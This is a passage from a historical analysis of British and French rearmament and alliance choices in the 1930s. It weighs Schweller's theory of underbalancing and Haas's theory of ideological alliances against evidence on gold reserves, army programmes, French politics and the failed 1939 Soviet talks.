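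Price's most striking evidence is that Britain lost more than £400 million of its gold reserves between March 1938 and the outbreak of war, much of it spent supporting the pound. The loss was about five times the army's budget for 1937–38. Price notes that the reserves had been stable before March 1938, even though Britain already had a substantial current-account deficit, and that the losses began when Germany annexed Austria. This suggests that frightened investors drained the reserves more than rearmament did. The government did not impose exchange controls until war broke out.

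The government could not simply spend the £400 million on the army, because some of the gold had come to London with foreign deposits, whose owners were entitled to withdraw them. Exchange controls might have kept the gold in the country, but might also have damaged London's banking business and alarmed other countries that held their reserves in pounds. Britain could have used gold to buy American machine tools and aircraft, but it would still have had to train its own toolmakers.

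Peden and Price differ partly over which policies to treat as fixed. Peden thinks the Treasury's estimates were probably not far wrong, given the controls available and the assumption that ministers would not cut social services. But these conditions were themselves political, so treating them as fixed would not give a fair benchmark. It would also be unfair to assume that a democracy at peace could have adopted a full war economy in 1936. A fair benchmark should be based on specific measures, such as import licences, exchange controls or a higher income tax, and on whether ministers rejected them because they would not work or because they would be unpopular.

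The Treasury's files from 1936 to 1938 could help settle this. Peden's case is stronger if officials estimated how much gold exchange controls would save and found that they would lose more than they gained. Price's case is stronger if officials refused on principle to consider controls. Historians would also need to compare each service's authorised spending with what factories delivered. If a service could not spend its allocation, a larger one would have achieved little at first, but if a factory had idle machines and trained workers but no orders, the financial limit was reducing Britain's weapons production.

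Economic limits on British rearmament were weaker in 1934 and 1935, when about two million people were out of work, interest rates were low and investors were not yet fleeing the pound. There were some technical reasons to wait, especially for the air force, which did not want to fill its squadrons with aircraft that would soon be obsolete. The army had less reason to wait, and orders placed then would have given firms time to train workers and build factories before the shortages of 1938. Ministers therefore faced these limits in 1938 partly because they had refused to spend more earlier.

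## France before 1914 and before 1940: one country, two outcomes

Britain and France differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of domestic politics. Britain had the Channel and an Asian empire that Japan threatened, while France shared a land border with Germany. Comparing France before 1914 with France before 1940 removes these differences. From 1871 to 1940, France had the same main rival, nearly the same frontiers and the same regime, the Third Republic, under which parliament could bring down a cabinet at any time. If France armed and found allies when it was united, and failed to when it was divided, geography cannot explain the difference.

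Even a united France would have found balancing harder in 1938 than in 1913, because other things had changed too. In 1911 Germany had about 65 million people and France 39 million. By 1939 Germany had more than 80 million and France 42 million, according to Garraud (2005), in *La politique française de réarmement de 1936 à 1940*. France was allied in 1914 with Russia, which bordered Germany, but had no such ally in 1939. It had also lost about 1.3 million soldiers in the First World War. Schweller also divides the years before 1914 into two periods, 1877 to 1898 and 1898 to 1913, and this comparison is cleaner because no such war separates them.

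### Schweller's reading of 1877 to 1913

In 1877 a royalist president dismissed a republican prime minister and lost the election that followed. The quarrel over whether France should be a republic continued for another two decades. In Herrington's summary, Schweller finds at least six groups among the elite: royalists and republicans, clericals and anticlericals, and supporters and opponents of colonial expansion. Republicans and anticlericals resisted military spending because they feared it would help the royalists and the Church regain power. Governments avoided anything that might upset domestic stability or prove costly abroad. Schweller concludes that France did little to balance against Germany, even as Bismarck built a network of alliances that excluded France.

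After 1898 these quarrels lost much of their force. The royalists ceased to matter, and in 1905 parliament separated Church and state. Republicans had little reason left to fear that a stronger army would restore their enemies. Colonial expansion slowed and the economy grew quickly. The government could raise more money and men from French society without endangering itself, and Schweller judges that it balanced more prudently as a result. Economic growth complicates the argument because it raises tax revenue in divided countries too.

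### Balancing in the divided years

France did much between 1877 and 1898 that looks like balancing. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, describes heavy investment in frontier fortresses and in railways to the north-eastern border. By 1890 these railways may have matched or exceeded Germany's in transport capacity. In 1886 France became the first power to adopt a small-bore magazine rifle with smokeless powder. An army law of 1889 cut the term of service from five years to three but raised the share of each year's conscripts who served the full term from half to 70%. That year the French army had 489,000 men in peacetime and the German army 468,000, although Germany had about ten million more people.

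Stevenson concludes that domestic resistance constrained France and Germany about equally in the 1880s and 1890s. This finding counts against Schweller's argument more than any single army law does, because the argument depends on French politics having been unusually obstructive.

The alliance with Russia is also hard to reconcile with his reading. The two governments negotiated it between 1891 and 1894, while French politics was in turmoil over the Panama scandal, in which a failing canal company had bribed members of parliament. Each promised to fight Germany if Germany attacked the other. The alliance ended France's twenty years of isolation and forced Germany to plan for a war on two fronts.

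France was able to seek an alliance with Russia largely because Germany declined to renew its own treaty with Russia in 1890. Before then, even a united France would have struggled to find a great-power ally, so its lack of allies in the 1880s is weak evidence of underbalancing. Very few people then had to agree to the alliance. The constitution allowed the president to ratify such an agreement and keep it secret, and parliament never voted on the military convention. An army bill, by contrast, needed majorities in two chambers. Domestic division may therefore obstruct internal balancing much more than external balancing, at least where a handful of ministers and generals can conclude an alliance alone.

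Schweller's reading fits the mid-1890s better. French military spending grew more slowly after the 1889 collapse of the political movement around General Georges Boulanger, a former war minister who had talked of revenge on Germany. Stevenson also notes that the Russian alliance arose from hostility to Britain as well as to Germany. From 1884 to 1904 France and Russia competed with Britain in building warships, which left them less to spend against Germany. A country is divided in the way Schweller describes when its colonial party wants a navy to oppose Britain and others want an army to oppose Germany.

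### Balancing in the cohesive years

The year 1898 is a strange starting date for a period of cohesion. That year the Dreyfus affair, over a Jewish officer wrongly convicted of treason, split the country between those who defended the army and those who defended him. In 1904 it emerged that the war ministry had been using reports from Masonic lodges to hold back the promotion of practising Catholics. In March 1905 parliament shortened military service from three years to two. Ten days later the German emperor landed at Tangier to challenge French plans for Morocco, and in June the French prime minister gave up his foreign minister rather than resist Germany's demands.

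Cabinet stability also changed in the wrong direction to explain when France armed. France shortened military service between 1899 and 1909, when it had three of the longest-lasting cabinets in the Republic's history. It then had eleven cabinets between July 1909 and June 1914, and the first ten lasted just under six months on average. One of these short-lived cabinets restored three-year service in August 1913 and fell four months later. If short-lived cabinets made a government too vulnerable to arm, France should have armed in the first decade of the century and faltered in the second.

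The timing of French policy matches German behaviour better. Germany provoked a second crisis over Morocco in 1911 and passed large army laws in 1912 and 1913, and France responded to the 1913 law with the three-year law. According to Stevenson, the diplomatic crises also inflamed popular nationalism and so weakened domestic resistance to army bills. Here the threat produced some of the cohesion, whereas Schweller's theory treats cohesion as existing beforehand and shaping the response.

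Schweller is still right that the main reason for opposing a stronger army changed. In the 1880s many republicans opposed one because they thought it might overthrow the Republic. In 1913 the Socialists and many members of the centre-left Radical party opposed the three-year law mainly because they disliked longer conscription and its expense. People with those objections are easier to outvote or win over with concessions than people who fear for the regime.

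### An army built to attack

Evan Resnick objects that Schweller's successful case, France before 1914, rested on an offensive military doctrine that may have helped cause the war. Stevenson's evidence gives this objection some support. France lengthened military service partly to prepare for Plan XVII, which called for a headlong offensive into Germany and replaced a plan to absorb an attack and then strike back. From 1911, French staff officers grew more confident that France and Russia could win a war. They shared their optimism with the Russians, who adopted a much more aggressive plan in 1912.

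German generals saw their advantage shrinking. The new law had temporarily weakened the French army, since two-thirds of the men under arms were fresh conscripts, but by 1916 the French reforms would be taking effect. This was one reason for Germany to risk war in 1914 instead of later. An adequate response to a threat has to take into account the danger of provoking the other side, and France and Russia do not seem to have done this enough.

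The doctrine probably provoked Germany less than the objection implies. Berlin worried most about Russia's recovery, and German war plans had long called for invading France through Belgium, whatever the French intended. A French army of the same size with a defensive plan would have alarmed the Germans almost as much. But the doctrine did enormous harm once the war began. On 22 August 1914 alone, about 27,000 French soldiers died, most of them in attacks in the Ardennes. France still had enough men to stop the Germans on the Marne in September, and Russia's invasion of East Prussia had drawn two German corps away from the west.

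Schweller's definition covers inefficient balancing as well as the absence of balancing, so he cannot dismiss the waste of so many soldiers as irrelevant. But his variables do not explain it. Cohesion helped France raise a large army but did not improve its understanding of how to use it.

### Coding France from 1933 to 1939

The 1930s look like a much clearer case of division. The table uses the same test of elite consensus as the one for Britain, namely what those able to block a programme would have accepted.

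| Variable | 1933–35 | 1936–37 | 1938–39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus on an adequate response | Low | High on army equipment; low on finance and allies | Low on allies until after Munich; high on arms |
| Elite cohesion | Low | Low | Low |
| Government vulnerability | High | High | High until April 1938, then much lower |
| Social cohesion | Low | Very low | Low, but rising in 1939 |

Herrington reports that Schweller sorts French leaders into three camps. Optimists thought Hitler was grandstanding. Realists thought only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists agreed he was dangerous but were willing to sacrifice Eastern Europe to keep peace in the West. The military historian Porch (2022), in *France in the Age of Total War*, finds similar disagreement among diplomats. Through 1936 the ambassador in Berlin, André François-Poncet, argued that Hitler merely wanted other states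 to recognise Germany as a great power.

There was more agreement on the principles of defence. The historian Klaus-Jürgen Müller, whom Porch quotes, found no fundamental dispute between soldiers and politicians over relying on a fortified frontier, conscription and foreign alliances. But these policies conflicted. France had promised to help Poland and Czechoslovakia, which it could do only by attacking Germany, yet it was building an army to fight from behind fortifications. Most of the elite supported this mistaken combination, so fragmentation does not explain it.

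Low elite cohesion did obstruct policy in other ways. Maurice Gamelin, the army's commander-in-chief, admitted that he and Édouard Daladier, the minister of war, were reluctant to share intelligence with a cabinet that included Georges Bonnet, a foreign minister known for leaks. France had no body like Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to reconcile rival assessments. The agriculture ministry repeatedly blocked trade concessions to the Danube states to protect French and colonial grain farmers from competition. Germany offered those states arms in exchange for produce and drew them into economic dependence.

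French governments were extremely vulnerable in the 1930s. France had fourteen cabinets between Hitler's appointment as chancellor and the outbreak of war, and the first thirteen lasted less than five months on average. On 6 February 1934 right-wing leagues and veterans rioted outside parliament, and about fifteen people died. Prime Minister Daladier won a vote of confidence that evening but resigned the next day. When German troops entered Austria in March 1938, France had no government, because one cabinet had resigned and the next had not yet taken office.

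These figures overstate the discontinuity, since the same politicians kept returning to office. Daladier ran the war ministry continuously from June 1936 until 1940 and became prime minister again in April 1938. Cabinets also lasted, on average, only about a month less than in the years before 1914, when France passed the three-year law. The riots and the talk of civil war set the 1930s apart from those years more than cabinet turnover does.

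The Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Radicals and Communists, won the election of spring 1936 under the Socialist leader Léon Blum. Nearly two million workers went on strike, and many occupied their factories. Blum's government gave them higher pay, paid holidays and a forty-hour week, and much of the right came to see it as a step towards communism. Later that year Blum declined to intervene in the Spanish Civil War, partly because he feared a military coup or a civil war in France. Yet when the government mobilised millions of men in September 1939, they reported in good order. The French were bitterly divided over property and power, but few refused to defend the country.

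### Fourteen billion francs

On 7 September 1936, three months after the strikes, this government adopted the largest peacetime arms programme the Republic had yet undertaken. Gamelin had estimated the army's needs at nine billion francs, a sum earlier governments had never given him. Daladier thought it too little and raised it to 14 billion over four years, according to Theatrum Belli, a French military history site. Chemins de mémoire, the French government's military history site, puts the increase over the general staff's request at 40%, which would imply a request of ten billion. Either way, politicians approved more than the army had asked for. Two more programmes followed.

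| Date | Preceding German move | Amount | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1936 | Entry into the Rhineland | 14 billion francs over four years | Mainly army equipment |
| May 1938 | Annexation of Austria | 12 billion francs | Especially anti-aircraft weapons |
| Spring 1939 | Occupation of Prague | Nearly 65 billion francs over 1940–43 | General expansion, only partly adopted |

French spending on new weapons and construction rose from 4.4 billion francs in 1935 to 46.7 billion in 1939. Wholesale prices nearly doubled over the same years, so the real increase was perhaps fivefold. In June 1936 the army had 34 modern medium and heavy tanks. By the armistice of June 1940, Garraud calculates, French factories had built 3,800 tanks, 6,000 to 7,000 anti-tank guns and 10,000 mortars. The tanks included more than 400 heavy B1s, compared with at most 300 of the most powerful German model.

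In 1936 Britain had a secure government and a fairly cohesive society, but it was still putting off building an army to fight on the Continent. France had neither advantage, yet it was already paying for such an army. A simple version of Schweller's theory would not predict this difference. The most obvious reason for it is that Germany could invade France by land.

The theory fits this case better if elite consensus is separated from the other three variables. Everyone who could have blocked the programme accepted it. Gamelin wanted the weapons, and Daladier wanted more of them. Blum's party had traditionally voted against military credits but would not bring down its own prime minister, and the Communists had supported national defence since 1935. The conservative opposition could hardly vote against arms. A left-wing government may have found it easier to rearm than a right-wing one, because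 the left would have resisted the same programme if the right had proposed it.

### What division cost

The government found it easier to approve 14 billion francs for rearmament than to raise the money. Blum feared that new taxes on consumption would turn the public against rearmament, so he borrowed. Investors expected large deficits to force a devaluation and moved their money abroad, which made devaluation more likely. The government devalued the franc within three weeks of adopting the programme, but investors soon began moving money abroad again. Blum resigned in June 1937 after the Senate refused him emergency financial powers. His successor, Camille Chautemps, and the new finance minister, Bonnet, cut defence spending to balance the budget. According to Porch, the cuts delayed some weapons and aircraft until 1939.

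The Bank of France, which private shareholders controlled until Blum reformed it, had long limited government borrowing. Porch cites the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner, who argues that the determination to keep the franc at its 1928 value in gold prolonged the depression and made governments timid in foreign crises. In March 1936, for example, the finance ministry urged restraint over the Rhineland because it expected a confrontation to cause a run on the franc.

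Capital flight could be evidence of low social cohesion, with wealthy people withholding resources from a government they detested, or it could be ordinary prudence. Anyone who expected the franc to fall had good reason to sell it, and Britain also lost gold in 1938 under a Conservative prime minister. Porch leaves the motive open. Political distrust seems to have played a part, because money returned to France from November 1938 under a conservative finance minister who was spending even more on arms. But by then the franc had lost more than half its 1936 value, so investors had less reason to fear another devaluation.

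The Popular Front's strikes and shorter hours did less harm to rearmament than the Vichy regime claimed when it blamed them for the lack of weapons after the defeat. Garraud points out that the strikes of 1936 came before the rearmament programme, whose funding began only in January 1937. The forty-hour week did slow production, because skilled workers were scarce and factories could not use all the machines they had. Employers also obstructed the programme. When the state nationalised workshops belonging to the arms makers Schneider and Brandt, the firms lured away staff, removed plans and built walls to cut the workshops off.

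Other obstacles had little to do with class conflict. French machine tools were on average twenty years old, compared with seven in Germany. The aircraft industry consisted of many small firms, and in the mid-1930s it had no modern designs ready to build. The state nationalised most of it in 1936 and began moving factories out of range of German bombers, and in 1937 production almost stopped. Daladier learned in 1938 that 35,000 French workers were making 40 aircraft a month while 80,000 Germans made 400, more than four times as many per worker. In March 1938 the head of the air force predicted that in a war the Germans would destroy his force within two weeks.

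France therefore underbalanced in only some respects after 1936. Its army programme, unlike Britain's, exceeded what the general staff had requested, but its air force fell far short of what its own commanders thought necessary. Garraud warns against inferring a failed arms policy from the defeat of 1940, since German rearmament was also chaotic and had started with almost no modern weapons. This is a fair defence of the army but not of the air force, whose inferiority Garraud accepts.

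### Daladier and Reynaud

Daladier's government, formed in April 1938, lasted almost two years. Parliament repeatedly gave it power to legislate by decree, so it no longer had to win a majority for each measure. In November Paul Reynaud became finance minister and issued decrees that raised taxes, cut civilian spending and in effect ended the forty-hour week. The unions called a general strike for 30 November, but it failed, and employers dismissed many of the strikers. From March 1939 defence factories could legally work a sixty-hour week.

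French industrial output rose by roughly a fifth between the autumn of 1938 and the following summer. From January to August 1939, arms made up 14.2% of industrial production by value, against 9% in Germany. Aircraft production rose from 40 a month in 1938 to 300 by the outbreak of war. But a new air plan ran late, and by April 1939 the air force had received only 433 of the first 1,878 aircraft. The government bought others from the United States, as members of a parliamentary committee had urged Daladier to do in November 1938, according to the archives of the French Sénat.

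Government vulnerability fell before the recovery, as Schweller would expect, but social cohesion did not improve. Reynaud's decrees set the government against the unions, and Frankenstein, in *State interference and rearmament in France 1935-1939*, sees the turn against labour as part of the bargain that won industry's cooperation. Between 1936 and 1938 neither workers nor employers could impose their terms. Daladier ended the deadlock by siding with the employers. Production rose, although workers resented his decision, not least because the state took 40% of their overtime pay.

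Public opinion also hardened as the threat grew. In an early French poll of October 1938, 57% approved of the Munich agreement and 37% did not. By July 1939, 76% thought France should use force if Germany tried to seize the free city of Danzig. Porch argues that resistance to Germany and Italy increasingly united the French in 1938 and 1939. As in 1912 and 1913, some of the cohesion came from the danger.

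The air force expected to receive its full complement of aircraft in March 1941, ten months after the German attack. Domestic division explains part of the delay, most clearly in the year after Blum's fall. But France had lost time earlier, when the government elected in 1932 cut public spending by a fifth and scaled back the army's plans for motorised units. The parties behind that cut agreed that France should disarm and balance its budget.

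## Fear of communism and the missing Soviet alliance

A Soviet alliance could have made up for much of the delay in British and French rearmament. According to *Fiasco* (Carley 2020), a history of the failed negotiations of 1939, the Red Army could mobilise 100 divisions at once, while Britain could send two to France in the first weeks of a war. An alliance would also have forced Germany to fight on two fronts. Many British and French leaders understood these advantages but hesitated, partly because the Soviet Union supported communist parties in their countries and colonies. An ally that helps a state against a foreign threat may also strengthen the government's enemies at home, so ideology can obstruct external balancing even when leaders agree about the military danger.

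### When ideological enemies ally

In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, the political scientist Mark Haas (2021) argues that two variables help determine whether ideological enemies join forces. One is susceptibility to ideological change, the risk that a rival ideology takes over at home. The other is ideological distance, how far apart the governing beliefs of two states' leaders are. In Haas's book *Frenemies* (2022), a shared danger pushes ideological enemies together while their differences pull them apart, which often delays cooperation. China and the Soviet Union became bitter enemies in the 1960s, but China didn't begin working with the United States against the Soviets until the 1970s.

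Haas's variable, susceptibility to ideological change, differs from Schweller's, government vulnerability. A cabinet about to lose an election to another moderate party is vulnerable in Schweller's sense, even if nobody expects a revolution. Haas is concerned with leaders who fear that friendship with an ideological enemy will make its ideas popular. An alliance can make the ally's sympathisers look patriotic, and a government cannot easily ban a party while asking that party's foreign patron for help.

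French conservatives had no such worry about Tsarist Russia before 1914, because tsarism had almost no supporters in France. *ВРАГ МОЕГО ВРАГА* ("My Enemy's Enemy"), a Russian review of the book (Eryashev and Makarycheva, 2022), describes how right-wing and centrist parties even used the alliance against the socialists, telling voters that France had to preserve it and so could not risk a left-wing government.

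The second variable involves three states, because leaders compare their distance from the potential ally with their distance from the aggressor. The review sets out four patterns:

| Ideological pattern | Expected response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The aggressor is closer than the potential ally | Side with the aggressor | Italy after 1934 |
| The two are about equally distant | Divided leaders, delay and mixed signals | Britain in the 1930s |
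| The aggressor is more distant than the potential ally | Ally | Saudi Arabia and the United States in the Cold War |
| The aggressor and the potential ally are close to each other | Court the potential ally to keep the two apart | France and Russia before 1914 |

Italy shows both the appeal of this scheme and its main difficulty. In July 1934 Mussolini sent troops to the Austrian border after Austrian Nazis murdered the chancellor, but by late 1936 he and Hitler were backing the same side in the Spanish Civil War. Haas attributes the change to a growing recognition that the two dictators thought alike. But Britain and France had meanwhile imposed sanctions on Italy over Ethiopia, which gave Mussolini a reason to change sides whatever he thought of Nazism.

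Eryashev and Makarycheva consider the theory testable, since a state that allied with an ideological enemy against an ideologically similar aggressor would contradict it. They also doubt that anyone can fully solve the problem of measuring ideology and perception. If a scholar infers ideological distance from the side a leader eventually chose, no case can contradict the theory. Speeches, party programmes and private letters from before the crisis are safer evidence.

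### Predictions for Britain and France

France was far more susceptible to communism than Britain. The French Communists went from about a dozen seats in 1932 to 72 in 1936, with 15% of the vote, while the British party had one seat. If fear of communism alone explained policy, French leaders should have resisted a Soviet alliance more than British leaders did. Their resistance should also have been strongest from 1936, when strikers occupied the factories, and weaker after the general strike of November 1938 failed.

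If ideological distance shaped parties' views of a Soviet alliance, socialists should have wanted one, because they considered Nazism much worse than communism. Conservatives disliked both and should have been divided. Some members of the British elite noted that the Nazis, unlike the communists, accepted capitalism.

Hitler's anti-communism also made a German–Soviet agreement seem nearly impossible. In Haas's account, British and French leaders therefore thought they could safely leave the Soviet Union to deal with Germany. Before 1914, by contrast, France had courted Russia because it worried that the German and Russian monarchies might combine against it. If this reasoning mattered in the 1930s, British and French leaders should have become more interested in an alliance with the Soviet Union whenever a German–Soviet agreement seemed more likely.

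### The pact of 1935

France and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of mutual assistance on 2 May 1935, two months after Germany reintroduced conscription. Pierre Laval, the anti-communist foreign minister who signed it, tied it to the slow procedures of the League of Nations and left out any military convention. But the treaty also helped him at home, because Stalin publicly approved of French rearmament and the French Communists, who had always opposed it, soon had to do the same. An alliance with an ideological enemy can evidently restrain that enemy's local followers as well as encourage them.

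The treaty nevertheless divided France. The Chamber of Deputies ratified it in February 1936 by 353 votes to 164, with most of the opposition coming from the right. Hitler then cited it as his excuse for sending troops into the Rhineland. Haas points out that aggressors often use ideological arguments in this way to separate potential allies.

French generals became less interested in the Soviet army over the next few months. Lucien Loizeau had reported favourably on it after watching its manoeuvres in September 1935. Victor Schweisguth watched them a year later and warned that Moscow hoped for a war between France and Germany that it could stay out of. The election and the factory occupations took place between the two visits. The Soviet government wanted staff talks to plan joint operations, and France let them fail in 1936 and 1937. Carley (2021), in *Response to Article Review 1052*,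 blames "flagrant bad faith" and intrigues within a divided French cabinet. Daladier, then minister of war, helped pass false rumours to Moscow that Soviet commanders were planning a coup.

The timing fits Haas's theory well, since France lost interest in strengthening the pact militarily just as communism seemed to be gaining at home. The theory fits Blum's government less well. Blum was a socialist whose majority included the Communists, so judging by ideological distance, he should have wanted the alliance more than Laval did. The obstruction came largely from the army and from Daladier's Radicals, whose consent Blum needed. Carley argues that collective security could work only if a national coalition from the left to the centre-right adopted it as policy. No such coalition was available once the French right associated the Soviet alliance with the Popular Front.

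### The talks of 1939

After Germany occupied Prague, Britain guaranteed Poland's independence, and in mid-April the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, proposed a full alliance with Britain and France. Stalin replaced Litvinov with Vyacheslav Molotov on 3 May. Britain rejected the proposal on 13 May, then accepted the principle of a three-power treaty on 24 May. The three governments spent the summer arguing over terms. British and French officers reached Moscow in August to discuss a military convention, but on 23 August the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany instead.

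France was consistently more willing than Britain to ally with the Soviet Union, although it had more reason to fear communism at home. In *Public Opinion, the Press, and the Failed Anglo-Franco-Soviet Negotiations of 1939*, Hucker finds that right-wing French papers repeatedly warned of the communist danger in France, while British conservative papers objected to a pact on diplomatic grounds. One French paper remarked that Britain could safely make a Soviet pact because communism had "no chance" there. The *Daily Mail* feared that a pact would rule out better relations with Italy, Spain and Japan. Despite the fear of communism in France, Daladier was astonished when Halifax expressed reservations about a French draft in May, and insisted that Moscow would accept nothing less.

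Haas's defenders can argue that by 1939 Daladier had broken the general strike and no longer depended on the Communists, so an alliance with Moscow carried less risk at home than in 1936. That is plausible, but France also needed Soviet help more, because Germany had become more dangerous and Czechoslovakia's army was gone. Comparing France with Britain cannot separate the domestic cause from the strategic one either, because only France shared a border with Germany.

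The evidence fits the predictions about parties better. Labour and the Liberals pressed for the alliance in Britain, as the Socialists and Communists did in France, while most of the opposition was on the right. Labour also distinguished between communism at home and abroad. In January 1939 it expelled Stafford Cripps, a leading left-winger, for campaigning for a popular front that would have included the Communists, and a few months later it demanded an alliance with Stalin.

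Churchill is hard to fit into this explanation, because he wanted to destroy Bolshevism in its infancy in 1919 but wanted an alliance with the Soviet Union twenty years later. The French conservative Henri de Kérillis also wanted the alliance. Both men had decided that Germany was the greater danger, which could mean either that they found Nazism more alien than communism or that they no longer chose allies by ideology.

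Officials also responded as expected to rumours that Germany and the Soviet Union were close to an agreement. After Litvinov's dismissal, Halifax's private secretary, Oliver Harvey, suspected a German–Soviet rapprochement. Hucker finds that this fear made the British and French foreign ministries press harder for a Soviet alliance. By late May most of the British cabinet agreed with them.

One condition based the proposed treaty with the Soviet Union on Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant, which dealt with sanctions. Chamberlain was pleased with this "most ingenious" condition because it would make the alliance temporary and let Britain revise it later. Historians disagree about his purpose. Louise Grace Shaw calls the condition deliberate sabotage, while Keith Neilson thinks it made the alliance more acceptable to Britons who were hostile to the Soviet Union.

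A letter Chamberlain wrote to one of his sisters in March 1939 suggests why his motives are hard to separate. He admitted that he profoundly distrusted Russia and its motives, doubted that its army could attack effectively, and added that smaller states such as Poland hated and suspected Russia. His distrust was partly ideological, but he did not mention revolution in Britain in the letter. Hucker adds that Chamberlain also opposed a Soviet pact because he thought it would end any chance of further appeasing Germany or Italy.

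Chamberlain's secure position made it easier for him to resist a Soviet alliance, which is the opposite of what Schweller's theory predicts. The Labour opposition was weak, so he could ignore left-wing criticism, whereas Daladier watched the left-wing press closely. A prime minister with a majority of ten in the spring of 1939 might well have signed with Moscow sooner.

### Revolution, class and party

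Haas's theory concerns the choice of an ally. Haslam, in *The Spectre of War*, makes a broader claim, that fear of communism made European governments lenient towards fascism. British ministers remembered that in the 1920s the Communist International, Moscow's organisation for spreading revolution, had helped lead a nationalist uprising in China that threatened British trade and investment. The French factory occupations and the Spanish Civil War revived this fear in 1936. Ministers did not much like the fascists, but they worried that if Hitler's regime collapsed, the communists would take over Germany. In Haslam's account, they therefore let Czechoslovakia fall in 1938 rather than allow Soviet power into central Europe.

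Two other scholars trace British policy to economic interests. Alexander Anievas (2011), in *The International Political Economy of Appeasement*, gives a Marxist account in which London's financiers, the Treasury and the Bank of England wanted balanced budgets and a stable pound. They expected all-out rearmament to strengthen the trade unions and state control of industry, and another great war to bring social upheaval. Kevin Narizny (2003), in *The Political Economy of Alignment*, argues that Conservative governments were less willing to make commitments on the Continent because their supporters did much of their business in the empire, while Liberal and Labour supporters depended more on trade with Europe and other industrial countries.

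All four accounts predict that Chamberlain's government would hesitate over a Soviet alliance, so his hesitation does not help us choose between them. Their predictions differ about other allies and about what would have changed his policy.

| Account | Attitude to non-communist allies against Germany | What should make leaders accept a Soviet alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Haas | Willing | Less communism at home, or a belief that Nazism is the more alien ideology |
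| Haslam | Wary, since Germany's defeat could spread communism | German conquest looking worse than revolution |
| Anievas | Wary if the alliance requires heavy spending or a long war | War becoming unavoidable, so that restraint no longer protects property |
| Narizny | Unwilling under Conservatives, willing under Labour or Liberals | A change of governing party |

Britain's treatment of France counts against relying on Haas alone. Ministers refused for years to prepare an army to help France, which was a democracy, so fear of a communist ally cannot be the reason. Anievas and Narizny both point to the business interests of the government's supporters. But those interests could hardly have changed between December 1937 and February 1939, when the same Conservative government reversed the policy. They may explain the original policy, but reports of a German attack explain the reversal better.

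Events over the next two months support Haas. Britain guaranteed Poland on 31 March, about two weeks after Prague fell, but took until 24 May to accept the principle of a treaty with the Soviet Union, whose army was far larger than Poland's. Something specific to the Soviet Union caused the delay. Money does not seem to have been the reason, because relying on an ally's 100 divisions would have cost Britain much less than raising its own. If Anievas is right that property mattered, the Treasury's concern for the budget was probably the less important part of that motive.

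Haslam's argument does not fit the timing well. Britain signed its naval treaty with Germany in June 1935 and accepted the German entry into the Rhineland in March 1936, before the French strikes and the war in Spain had revived the fear of revolution. Memories of the 1920s could explain this leniency, but not why policy changed in 1939, since those memories were constant.

Haslam also argues that the Czechs and Poles feared Bolshevism even more than they feared Germany. This fits Poland better than Czechoslovakia, which signed its own pact with Moscow in May 1935. But the Czechs made Soviet help conditional on France acting too, so they were unwilling to rely on the Soviet Union alone.

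Narizny's account is hard to test with prewar evidence because Conservatives dominated the governing coalition from the 1931 election onwards. Labour joined the government in May 1940, and within weeks Britain sent Cripps to Moscow as ambassador to improve relations. Narizny would expect this, but with France collapsing, almost any British government would have looked for help. Cripps achieved little until Germany invaded the Soviet Union a year later, because Stalin no longer thought Britain had much to offer.

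### Why Britain did not join Germany

In *When states appease*, Trubowitz and Harris object that anti-communism alone should have pushed Britain into an alliance with Germany against the Soviet Union. Britain never sought one. It rearmed against Germany and in September 1939 declared war on Germany but not on the Soviet Union, although Soviet troops invaded Poland two weeks after the Germans did.

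The objection is strongest against the claim that ministers simply feared communism more than fascism. Haslam can reply that ministers wanted Germany to survive as a barrier to communism but did not want it to dominate Europe. That would explain why they were lenient toward Germany without allying with it, but it adds a second motive, fear of German power, and so concedes part of the objection.

Haas can answer more easily because the theory already includes that second motive. Haas would expect leaders who thought the two dictatorships about equally far from their own beliefs to side with neither, and to hesitate while they waited for one to weaken the other. To refute Haas, Trubowitz and Harris would need to show that most British leaders thought Nazism clearly closer to their own beliefs and still refused to side with it.

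### Soviet strength and Polish territory

Leaders also had military reasons for caution. By 1939, Stalin's purges had killed three of the Red Army's five marshals and thousands of its officers. Photiadou (2021), in *Article Review 1052*, adds that British intelligence underestimated Soviet strength and overestimated Germany's. The purges also made Stalin seem unreliable, because he wanted foreign allies against Germany but had killed several of his most anti-German commanders.

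Carley regards the purges as a pretext, at least for the French refusal to hold staff talks. The dates partly support this, since Schweisguth's hostile report came eight months before the senior commanders were arrested. For 1939, a better test is whether views of the alliance changed with views of the army. The British and French attachés in Moscow reported that the Red Army was recovering and would be a serious obstacle to an invader. By May the British general staff thought the Soviet Union worth having as an ally, and most ministers came to support an alliance that month, so their military doubts seem to have been sincere. Chamberlain heard the same advice and kept resisting, so doubts about the Red Army were probably not his main reason.

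His point about offensives was also weaker than it sounds, because even an army that could only defend Soviet territory would have forced Germany to keep troops in the east. Later evidence of the Red Army's ability was mixed. It routed a Japanese force in Mongolia in late August 1939 but performed badly against Finland that winter.

Poland was an obstacle that neither London nor Paris controlled. The Soviet Union had no border with Germany, so its troops could reach the Germans only through Poland or Romania, and Poland refused to let them in. The Polish elite detested communism, but Poland had also fought the Soviets in 1920, held land that Moscow wanted, and suspected that Soviet troops would not leave. It might have refused even if a tsar had still ruled Russia.

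Poland's refusal explains much of the deadlock in August but much less of the delay before it. Photiadou notes that Britain and France pressed Warsaw without success, while Carley argues that Chamberlain used Polish objections as an excuse. Britain had weakened its position by guaranteeing Poland in March without requiring it to accept Soviet help. On 21 August Daladier authorised the head of the French mission, General Joseph Doumenc, to sign a military convention without Polish consent, but by then Stalin had agreed to receive Hitler's foreign minister.

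### A public in favour

British voters did not share any worry their leaders had about communism spreading among them. In an April 1939 Gallup poll that Carley cites, 87% favoured an alliance with France and the Soviet Union and 7% opposed it. Hucker finds that support in the British and French press was strongest from mid-April to early June, although French papers remained more divided. Even the *Daily Express*, which had attacked the policy as the encirclement of Germany, concluded that the people wanted a military alliance with Russia.

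This evidence rules out voters' hostility as the reason for British delay that spring, but fear among the elite could still have been a reason, since politicians may worry about the long-run effects of a policy that is popular now. Chamberlain could also discount the evidence, because most of the British elite distrusted opinion polls and his sisters assured him that the ordinary people they met supported him. Still, he acknowledged in cabinet on 5 May that rejecting the Soviet proposals would dismay the public, and Hucker counts public pressure among the reasons Britain accepted a three-power treaty later that month.

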